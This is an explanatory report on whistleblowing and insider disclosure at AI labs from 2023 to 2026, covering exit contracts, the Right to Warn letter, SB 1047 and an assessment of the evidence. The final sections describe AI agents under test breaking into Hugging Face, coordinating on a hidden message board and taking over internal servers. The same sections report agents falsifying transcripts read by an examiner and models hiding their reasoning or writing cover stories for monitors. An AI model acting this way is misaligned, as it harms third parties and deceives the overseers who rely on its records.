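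OpenAI then told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, and released former employees from the clause unless the obligation was mutual. AIWI counts five people who have publicly confirmed their release, while by one estimate over 500 signed. Most of the others had no particular reason to announce a release, so their silence is not evidence that OpenAI failed to release them.

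OpenAI's statement that it had never cancelled anyone's equity may well be true, but the threat could still keep people quiet, because they had to decide whether to sign without knowing whether it would act on it. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, according to Tech Policy Press.

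### The letter of 4 June

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, approached Kokotajlo after the Vox story and represented him and his colleagues without charge. Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer, organised an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared on 4 June 2024 with 13 signatures. Eleven signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, all prominent AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

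The signatories did not report a particular incident. They argued that employees needed more freedom to report one:

1. Advanced AI could cause serious harm, ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that might end in human extinction.
2. AI companies hold a great deal of private information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how large the risks are.
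3. They have only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. They also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, which special corporate structures cannot overcome.
4. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, few people other than present and former staff can make them answer to the public.
5. Confidentiality agreements prevent employees from raising concerns outside the company, ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal acts, and some employees reasonably fear retaliation.

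This argument does not require extinction to be likely, because a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks would be reason enough to want warnings. The exit contracts had just provided good evidence that agreements were silencing staff. The claim that employees are among the few who can hold companies accountable is weaker, since outside researchers can test released models themselves. It is much stronger for unreleased models and skipped safety tests, because outsiders may have nothing to examine.

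The signatories addressed their requests to the companies, not to legislators. They asked each company to commit to:

- making and enforcing no agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and not punishing such criticism by interfering with vested equity;
- providing a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- supporting open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets;
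- not retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last request was the most controversial because it covered the release of confidential information. The signatories agreed that employees should not release such information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public. This mattered in 2024 because the government had no clear office to receive voluntary reports about AI capabilities, as *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) pointed out.

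### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

One or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about the company's contracts. Their lawyers also wrote to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, on 1 July, and the *Washington Post* reported the letter on 13 July. Like Frances Haugen's lawyers, they took a concern about public safety to an agency that protects investors. The relevant SEC rule forbids companies from impeding people who try to report possible securities violations to the agency.

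*Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), by the whistleblowers' law firm, KKC, lists four alleged violations. It says that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that employees had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep the terms of their contracts secret, and give up the rewards Congress created for whistleblowers. The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure clause, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and present staff about their rights.

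OpenAI spokeswoman Hannah Wong said the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights, according to Legal Dive. By then OpenAI had also promised to change its exit papers. The lawyers had already argued against accepting such a promise as a defence, citing a 2015 case in which the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR even though it had agreed to correct its agreements.

The complaint brought questions from Congress. In a July letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), five senators asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would remove any provisions that penalised employees for raising concerns. They also asked whether OpenAI still planned to devote 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research, as it had promised. Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked for the revised contracts and for records of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information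 to federal authorities. The SEC has not said publicly whether it acted on the complaint or considered the contracts illegal.

### Lab employees and SB 1047

OpenAI's promises did not stop another lab from writing similar contracts. California's SB 1047 would have made part of what the signatories wanted law. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to write safety plans and take precautions against catastrophic harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of the bill with three paragraphs from the Right to Warn letter, which had appeared two weeks earlier.

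At that stage the bill protected employees who told California's attorney general that a developer was breaking the new rules. By August it also protected those who warned that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, had also signed the June letter. He and Kokotajlo wrote that if a developer was doing something seriously unsafe, its employees "will be the first to know".

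On 9 September a larger group of current and former lab employees published a statement supporting the bill. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signatories, while Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported around 120. The signatories warned that powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and said companies could feasibly test for such dangers. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, and Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah both signed.

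Thirty-seven signatories worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 for Google DeepMind, 15 for OpenAI and three for Meta. This is good evidence that the concern went well beyond a few people who had left OpenAI on bad terms. It is weaker evidence that employees felt free to disclose an incident, since they could support a public bill without revealing anything confidential, and some still signed anonymously.

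OpenAI said the bill would slow innovation. Anthropic asked for changes and then judged the bill probably beneficial overall but, according to Fortune (2024), declined to explicitly support or oppose the final version. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. A successor, SB 53, became law a year later and covers reports of catastrophic risk as well as legal violations (LawAI, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*).

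### Objections to a right to warn

Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets. LawAI notes that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring an employee who had access to them. The Right to Warn signatories had already accepted that open criticism should not expose trade secrets. Saunders and Kokotajlo made a similar point about SB 1047, which let companies redact sensitive details from published safety plans and protected only disclosures to officials. These limits largely address the concern about trade secrets for reports to a government, but not for disclosures to a newspaper, where the employee alone decides how much confidential detail is necessary.

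Publishing evidence of a dangerous capability can also help people who want to use it. Details of how a model assisted with a weapon, for example, might serve as instructions. But *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warns that people who lack a trusted way to report may publish too early and alert malicious actors. Secure channels would therefore reduce the danger that critics of public disclosure fear. However, the signatories did not name an independent organisation that could receive such reports, understand them and keep them safe from spies.

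Employees may also misjudge what they see. A tester who finds an alarming result may not know that another team has fixed the fault. Ed Pierson's warnings about Boeing's factory were sincere, but the problems he described did not cause the crashes. Warnings about future AI systems are even harder to check because the harm has not yet happened.

Lawmakers can deal with this partly by setting a threshold. The law protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and a federal AI bill introduced in 2025 uses similar wording. Bullock and Arnold think this test would probably exclude fears of highly speculative harm. An employee worried about extinction in general would then have no protection, but one with a test result showing a specific danger might. The signatories' preference for boards, regulators and expert bodies also helps, because these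 can ask the company for facts the employee lacks. Outsiders usually know even less than employees. Ziegler told CNN that it was "really hard to tell from the outside" how seriously OpenAI took its safety commitments.

A right to warn might make people inside labs less candid. Managers who fear disclosure may stop recording their doubts or restrict who can read research, as Meta did after Haugen's leak. But employees already have reasons to hold back. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that lab staff may censor themselves when outside reviewers question them, because they benefit when a model is released or the company's value rises, or because they fear breaching a confidentiality agreement. It recommends credibly anonymous interviews and strong whistleblower protections. There is little direct evidence on which effect is larger, but a confidential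 channel should harm candour less than a leak to the press.

Asking employees to use confidential channels first would not change what most of them do. In AIWI's six published cases of named whistleblowers at AI and technology companies, most raised their concerns internally and went outside the company after that failed. The objections therefore support the order the signatories proposed. They are strongest against letting employees go public before an adequate process exists, but under the letter's terms a company could end that freedom by creating one.

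### What the companies changed

OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held responded to the Right to Warn letter by saying the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She mentioned an anonymous hotline, opened in April 2024, and a new safety committee. Her statement did not promise to protect employees who published confidential information. Google did not respond to reporters' requests for comment.

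Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing them from its standard severance agreements since 1 June. He added that Anthropic would not enforce existing agreements and that people who had signed one were free to say so.

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. According to AIWI, it was then still the only major AI company to have published its full policy. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, scored companies on whether they had made clear that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements could not block safety reports.

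| Company | Full whistleblowing policy public in January 2026? | Score for agreements, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 7 |
| Anthropic | No, but it had shared details and promised to publish | 10 |
| Google | No | 7 |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | No | 0 |

Anthropic was the only company to state explicitly that such agreements could not prevent safety-related whistleblowing. But employees comparing labs could not read the rest of its policy. OpenAI's published policy forbids retaliation and says that employees may report to government agencies. AIWI found that the ban on retaliation may not be legally binding, that the policy leaves unclear how independent investigators would be of the company's lawyers and executives, and that OpenAI does not rule out using legal privilege to keep findings secret.

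## What AI lab insiders have disclosed since 2023

Insiders at AI companies, including some signatories of the Right to Warn letter, have made more specific disclosures than the letter did. Some disclosed events that a company had kept from the public, such as a hacker's break-in. Others described broken promises or weak processes, such as hurried safety tests. Still others made forecasts, usually that AI systems will escape human control.

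Disclosures about events, processes and forecasts need different evidence. A dated record or an admission can settle whether an event happened. Showing that a process is weak usually takes an internal document or accounts from several employees, since one person may have seen an unusually bad week. Nobody can confirm a forecast in advance, so an insider can show only that people who work closely with the technology believe it, and explain why.

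### Two events that companies kept quiet

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from a staff forum, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the whole staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, according to Jackson's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (2024), but they did not tell the public. Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* notes that the *New York Times* reported the breach on 4 July 2024, relying on two people familiar with it.

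OpenAI did not deny the story. It said the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*. It also believed that the hacker had acted alone and had no link to a foreign government, so it saw no threat to national security and did not inform the FBI. That reasoning is questionable, because a lone hacker can sell stolen information. The breach was a concealed incident that outsiders had little chance of detecting unless the hacker talked.

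The other event left a public trace from the start. On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the exchange was authentic, but Microsoft acknowledged in February 2023 that Sydney was a precursor of its new Bing chatbot. Semafor pointed out that Microsoft had not initially disclosed testing the chatbot in India.

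OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" meant to review new models before release. In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. He said he had heard this from others. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, replied that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, according to the NZ Herald's reprint of the article. Outsiders could find the test but could not tell whether the board had approved it.

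After a *New Yorker* investigation in April 2026, Microsoft reversed its denial and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft did not confirm that the approval was missing, but other insiders support Kokotajlo on that point too. One is Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's board. As she left a board meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman had briefed the board for hours without mentioning it, according to a passage of the investigation that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Kokotajlo's account, though second-hand, was more accurate than Microsoft's flat denial.

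### Promises and safety checks at OpenAI

Most disclosures about OpenAI describe how the company works rather than a particular event. Jan Leike, who led its "superalignment" team with the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". His criticism was serious, but it gave outsiders little to check.

Two years later, four people who worked on the superalignment team or closely with it told the *New Yorker* that it received between one and two per cent of OpenAI's computing power, not the promised 20 per cent. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest machines, "with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI reserved better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes. Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who told him that the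 promise had never been realistic. Four people agreeing on a figure is fairly strong evidence, though the company's usage records would be better.

Staff also said that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests. They had just nine days to test GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024, according to sources cited by Fortune (2024). In a newspaper report reprinted by the Sun Journal, an OpenAI representative largely conceded that the schedule was short but disputed that it was unsafe. He said the company had known the schedule would be tight, held "dry runs" beforehand and agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming.

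A year later, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the *Financial Times* that the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. They also said that testers had examined earlier versions of models rather than the ones released to the public. In one earlier case, testers did not find dangerous capabilities until two months into their work. That delay is the best reason to worry about a nine-day test, because it suggests that some faults take longer to find. *Anonymous Sources*, a set of case summaries by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, reports that METR, an outside group that tests models, corroborated the complaint about testing time.

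Two former employees described weak security at OpenAI. After the 2023 breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024 and said the dismissal had nothing to do with the memo, while The Information reported that the company had accused him of leaking, according to Fortune (2024). In September 2024 William Saunders, one of the Right to Warn signatories, told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. The breach supports Aschenbrenner's general concern but does not confirm Saunders's claim that employees could have stolen models.

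The longest dispute is about what Altman told OpenAI's board. The board fired him in November 2023 and reinstated him less than five days later, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. At the time it said little about its reasons. Insiders supplied them later:

- Altman told the board that the joint safety board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, learned that it had approved only one.
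- He did not tell the board about the India test.
- Board members were surprised to learn that he personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, worth $175 million.

These points come from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Sutskever had also compiled about seventy pages of internal messages and personnel documents for his fellow board members. They included photographs taken with a phone, apparently so that the company would not notice. He sent his memos as disappearing messages. Farrow and Marantz (2026) reviewed the memos and report in the New Yorker's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* that the first item on a list of Altman's alleged habits is "Lying".

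Altman attributed the criticism to his tendency to avoid conflict. Board members remembered a call in which he admitted that he could not change, and he said he did not recall it. Several of his accusers had helped remove him, so they had reason to justify the decision. But the internal messages date from before the firing, and Murati, who supplied some of the material, says everything she shared was accurate. Farrow and Marantz found many alleged deceptions that might each seem minor, rather than a single decisive document. There is strong evidence that senior colleagues had stopped trusting Altman, but weaker evidence that any one deception endangered the public.

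In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published "The OpenAI Files", a collection of such complaints. Tech Oversight (2025) says the collection draws on more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. Fortune (2025) noted that much of the material had already appeared in the press. The collection is a useful index, but it does not independently confirm the articles it cites.

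### Copyright, chatbot rules and copied models

Suchir Balaji, who had helped gather the data for training GPT-4, told the *New York Times* in October 2024 that OpenAI had broken copyright law. He argued that ChatGPT competes with the books and articles used to train it, so the training was not "fair use", the American exception for some unlicensed copying. OpenAI replied that fair use protected its methods. Publishers and authors were already suing the company over this practice, and Balaji mainly added an insider's opinion on a legal question that only courts can settle. He died in November 2024. San Francisco's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, which his parents dispute.

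In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document, some 200 pages long, that allowed the company's chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Meta's legal and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it. Within weeks, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and a senator opened an investigation. The document did not show how often such conversations took place, but it proved that Meta had permitted them in writing, whereas a parent who found one disturbing conversation could have taken it for a malfunction.

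More than 30 current and former workers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told Business Insider that users had asked the company's chatbot, Grok, for child sexual abuse material and that Grok had sometimes produced it. According to AIWI, xAI made no reports in 2024 to the American clearinghouse for such material, which received 67,000 AI-related reports from other companies that year. A lack of reports would not confirm what Grok produced.

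The least certain case involves the Chinese technology company Huawei. In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI compared the parameters of Huawei's Pangu Pro model with those of a model from Alibaba, another Chinese company. It found a correlation of 0.927, whereas comparisons of similar models rarely exceed 0.7, and concluded that Huawei had not trained Pangu from scratch. Someone claiming to work at Huawei then posted an account on GitHub, a site for sharing software. According to AIWI's *INSIDE AI #16*, this person said that one team had repeatedly taken rivals' trained models and presented them as its own, and had trained on "dirty data" to remove traces of the original models.

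Huawei denied the copying but acknowledged using open-source code, as many developers do. Nobody has publicly established who wrote the account. It agrees with HonestAGI's analysis, but the author could have read that analysis first, which weakens the corroboration. A forger could also have invented the story of office rivalry that fills much of the post. The claim deserves further tests of the models, which anyone can run because Huawei has published Pangu's parameters.

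### Jacob Coxon's warning

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*).

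In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon said he worried that competition would later force companies to cut corners. He did not reveal a hidden incident, and said that in his four months at Anthropic he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, although he still had a stake in OpenAI. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but his forecast could still be wrong.

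Two current Anthropic employees publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Nolan (2026) adds, in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, that in a 2022 survey the typical machine learning researcher already gave a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or something similarly severe.

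On 5 October Coxon testified voluntarily to the New York City Council and said it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control". Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified under subpoena. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. In 2024 Kokotajlo had put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent. These estimates cover different outcomes and periods, so they are not directly comparable, but they differ enough to suggest that inside knowledge does not settle how likely a catastrophe is.

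Coxon and Turner also made claims about working practices. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that staff no longer review it very carefully. Turner said that he had sent Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures for a deal with the Pentagon. He said Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals. An investigator could check these claims by finding the people and records involved, but could not check a probability of extinction that way.

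Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI told the council that she did not know the probability of catastrophe and that even 1 per cent would be unacceptable. Logan Graham of Anthropic said the company welcomed "smart regulation" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Neither reply contradicted the forecasts. By then Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had all publicly agreed that AI development should slow down.

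Researchers and company executives had discussed AI's dangers openly for years, so the council's speaker, Julie Menin, went too far when she said that "whistleblowers are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). Coxon did make far more people aware of them. The OECD's public database of AI incidents and hazards has an entry for his resignation, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). Anyone who uses such a database to count harmful events would first have to remove entries like this one.

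### From named to unnamed sources

AIWI has published six case studies of named whistleblowers, covering nearly a decade, and summaries of 16 anonymous disclosures made between March 2025 and February 2026. It concludes that anonymous reporting has become far more common.

The comparison overstates the change. AIWI found more than 70 cases and published 22, according to its *Case Studies*. Leike, Aschenbrenner and Balaji gave their names but are not among the six. A case counted as anonymous may be any news story with unnamed sources, and one such case includes public criticism by a named OpenAI employee. AIWI also did not ask the companies to comment. Since its count ended, named insiders have become more prominent again. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI.

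Insiders who give their names mostly offer forecasts, opinions and general criticism, while many of the internal details come from unnamed sources. Unnamed employees told reporters about the 2023 breach, the hurried tests, Meta's rules and Grok's output. The main exceptions are Kokotajlo, who gave details of the India test under his own name, and Saunders, who did so about security.

The largest recent anonymous disclosure appeared in Axios on 24 November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described debates about whether to keep such models internal or stop training new ones. They said the models were difficult, or even impossible, to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning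 or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Neither company disputed the central claim in its reply. The number of sources makes it very likely that the debates are real, although some sources worked outside the two companies. The claims about containment are harder to judge because the article doesn't identify a specific test or date. An unreleased version of Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, which confirms that such models are powerful but not that they are hard to control.

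### Why few disclosures concern hidden events

| Kind | Disclosure | Source and evidence | Company's reply | Corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | OpenAI breach (July 2024) | Two unnamed people; testimony | No customer data taken, no security threat | OpenAI's own explanation |
| Event | GPT-4 test in India (June 2024) | Kokotajlo; second-hand testimony | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed the model used | User's 2022 complaint; other OpenAI insiders |
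| Event | Copied models at Huawei (July 2025) | Self-described employee; online post | Denied copying | Outside analysis, possibly not independent |
| Process | Neglect of safety research (May 2024, April 2026) | Leike, then four unnamed people; testimony | OpenAI disputes favouring commercial work | The four agree on the figure |
| Process | Hurried GPT-4o tests (2024) | Unnamed people; testimony | Preparation and a fallback plan made it safe | OpenAI agreed that time was tight |
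| Process | Weak security (2024) | Aschenbrenner and Saunders; memo and Senate testimony | Aschenbrenner's dismissal was unrelated to his memo | The 2023 breach, in part |
| Process | Altman's dealings with the board (2023–2026) | Board members and executives; messages and testimony | Altman disputes or does not recall parts | Several witnesses and earlier messages |
| Process | Use of copyrighted work (October 2024) | Balaji; testimony and legal argument | Fair use | The practice was known; its legality was disputed |
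| Process | Meta's chatbot rules (August 2025) | Unnamed employee; internal document | Confirmed and revised | Meta's confirmation |
| Forecast | Loss of control (September 2026) | Coxon; opinion | Companies stressed safety and openness to regulation | Colleagues share the belief |
| Forecast | Models too dangerous to release (November 2026) | Over two dozen unnamed people; testimony | New safety rules and delays | Number of sources, for the debates only |

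Only three of these eleven disclosures are mainly about events, and one of the three is unverified. AIWI's 16 anonymous cases show a similar pattern. Three of the 16 describe hidden events, past or ongoing: Grok's abusive output, a tool OpenAI built to trace leaks, and the alleged use of Grok to monitor American federal employees. Two others help explain events that outsiders could already see, such as Grok's antisemitic posts. The remaining 11 are mostly about policies, staffing, contracts and unkept promises. Another reader might classify one or two cases differently, but cases about events would still be a minority.

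One reason is that far more employees know about working conditions than about any single event. A whole team can see that its testing time has shrunk, while only a handful of people may know about a security failure. Sometimes no employee knows about a failure, so none can disclose it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

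Opinions are also safer to publish than facts. An employee can say that the industry is reckless without revealing anything confidential, but an account of a specific breach almost always includes information covered by a contract. This would explain why so many insiders make forecasts under their own names but describe what happened at work anonymously. Some insiders also resign because of where their company is heading, so they naturally talk about the future.

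The disclosures also over-represent unhappy employees, because contented staff have less reason to write publicly about their employer and reporters have less reason to seek them out. One exception is Calvin French-Owen, who left OpenAI in 2025 and published a mostly favourable account. He wrote that safety was "more of a thing than you might guess", though he thought the company should publish more of its safety work.

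It is also possible that AI companies have hidden few serious events. The small number of disclosures is weak evidence for that, because OpenAI's entire staff heard about the 2023 breach and the public did not learn of it for another fifteen months.

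## How the AI incidents of 2026 were discovered

OpenAI's 2023 breach left nothing for the public to see. In several 2026 incidents, however, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software themselves) acted on computers that their developers did not own. A developer controls its own internal messages, but not the logs of a company its agents break into or the pages of a public wiki they edit.

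The table below shows who deserves credit for each step in making the year's main incidents public: discovery, attribution, publication and proof of knowledge. A question mark means the credit is inferred, and a dash means nobody clearly deserves it.

| Incident | Who noticed it | Who attributed it | Who told the public | Who showed that the company already knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Hugging Face | OpenAI, with help from Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI, for earlier warnings only |
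| Message board on a German wiki (OpenAI) | The wiki's moderator, then outside researchers | Outside researchers | The researchers and Reuters | Unnamed sources, supported by server logs |
| Agents' posts on other small sites | Researchers and volunteers | Mostly nobody | Researchers, volunteers and the press | – |
| Activity on Wikimedia's servers (OpenAI, according to Wikimedia) | Wikimedia | Wikimedia | Wikimedia | – |
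| Breach of an Australian government site (OpenAI) | OpenAI? | OpenAI? | OpenAI, unnamed sources and the press | – |
| Attempts to hack US government sites (OpenAI) | OpenAI? | OpenAI? | OpenAI, unnamed sources and the press | – |
| 53 ChatGPT users' images posted online (OpenAI) | OpenAI? | OpenAI? | OpenAI, unnamed sources and the press | – |
| Four cases of break-ins during tests (Anthropic) | Anthropic? | Anthropic | Anthropic | – |
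| Break-in during a test (Meta) | Meta? | Meta | Meta? | – |
| Break-ins during tests (Google) | Google? | Google | Google? | – |
| Attack on a software project during a government test (Anthropic's model) | UK AI Security Institute? | UK AI Security Institute | UK AI Security Institute | – |
| Account of the Tumbler Ridge attacker (OpenAI) | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI? | *Wall Street Journal* | Unnamed sources |

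### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. No one at OpenAI had to tell Hugging Face about the attack, because the agents had been running commands on Hugging Face's own servers.

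OpenAI did not at first recognise the attack as its own, and contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruders had reached any of its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, which staff linked to a hacking test. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its intruder. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned from this conversation that it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

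In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that it "detected suspicious internal activity on July 19" and, a day later, connected this to the break-in at Hugging Face. The alert was about a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, which, by its account, did not contribute to the break-in. OpenAI's sentence is accurate, but a hurried reader could think it had detected the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had also received several earlier warnings.

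| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw or did | What happened at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | – |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents scanning the internal network during a hacking test. On-call staff advised that the test could continue | – |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software server, and shut it down | – |
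| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | – |
| 11–13 July | No reported alert | Agents broke in |
| 16 July | – | The company announced the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked whether its own data was safe | The company was already investigating |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems | – |
| 20 July | Staff found the stolen credentials and made the connection | The company confirmed that it had replaced two of them |
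| 21 July | OpenAI announced its role | – |

The early warnings prove that some OpenAI staff knew agents were communicating with one another and breaking into internal software. The warnings came before the attack on Hugging Face, so they do not prove that OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the message board. It also concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. These admissions are credible because OpenAI had an interest in leaving them out.

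Willison compiled his timeline from a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August, so it is only partly an outside check. It differs from the later report in dating OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July instead of 17 July. Willison also says OpenAI deleted the agents' messages after the outage in early July, while OpenAI writes that it preserved the server's storage. Both could be true if staff kept a copy before clearing the server. Hugging Face's announcement is better outside evidence and establishes the order of events, since the
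victim published it three days before the alert that started OpenAI's investigation.

If Hugging Face had missed the break-in, OpenAI would probably have found it anyway, because its own alert on 19 July led to the stolen credentials within a day. OpenAI would then have had to decide whether to tell anyone besides the victim. If OpenAI's alert had failed instead, Hugging Face might have identified the culprit by itself. It told OpenAI on 20 July that it had already found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

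### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders examine part of the incident. Two employees of METR, which tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in late July and August. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them fuller records after they had pointed out gaps.

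METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators worked from a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Nobody at Hugging Face could have counted the agents or read their reasons for joining the attack.

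These agents believed that an automated examiner would read their transcripts, and some of them falsified entries. METR found successful falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it on a small scale. There was too much text for three people to read, so METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

METR could not test OpenAI's account of how it detected the attack. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which ended before Hugging Face's announcement, and excluded its own response to the incident. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Most of the middle column in the table of dates therefore relies on OpenAI's unverified statements, except for the entries on OpenAI's exchanges with Hugging Face, which Hugging Face could have contradicted.

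OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from METR's text. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments. Unusually, the investigators also disclose that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

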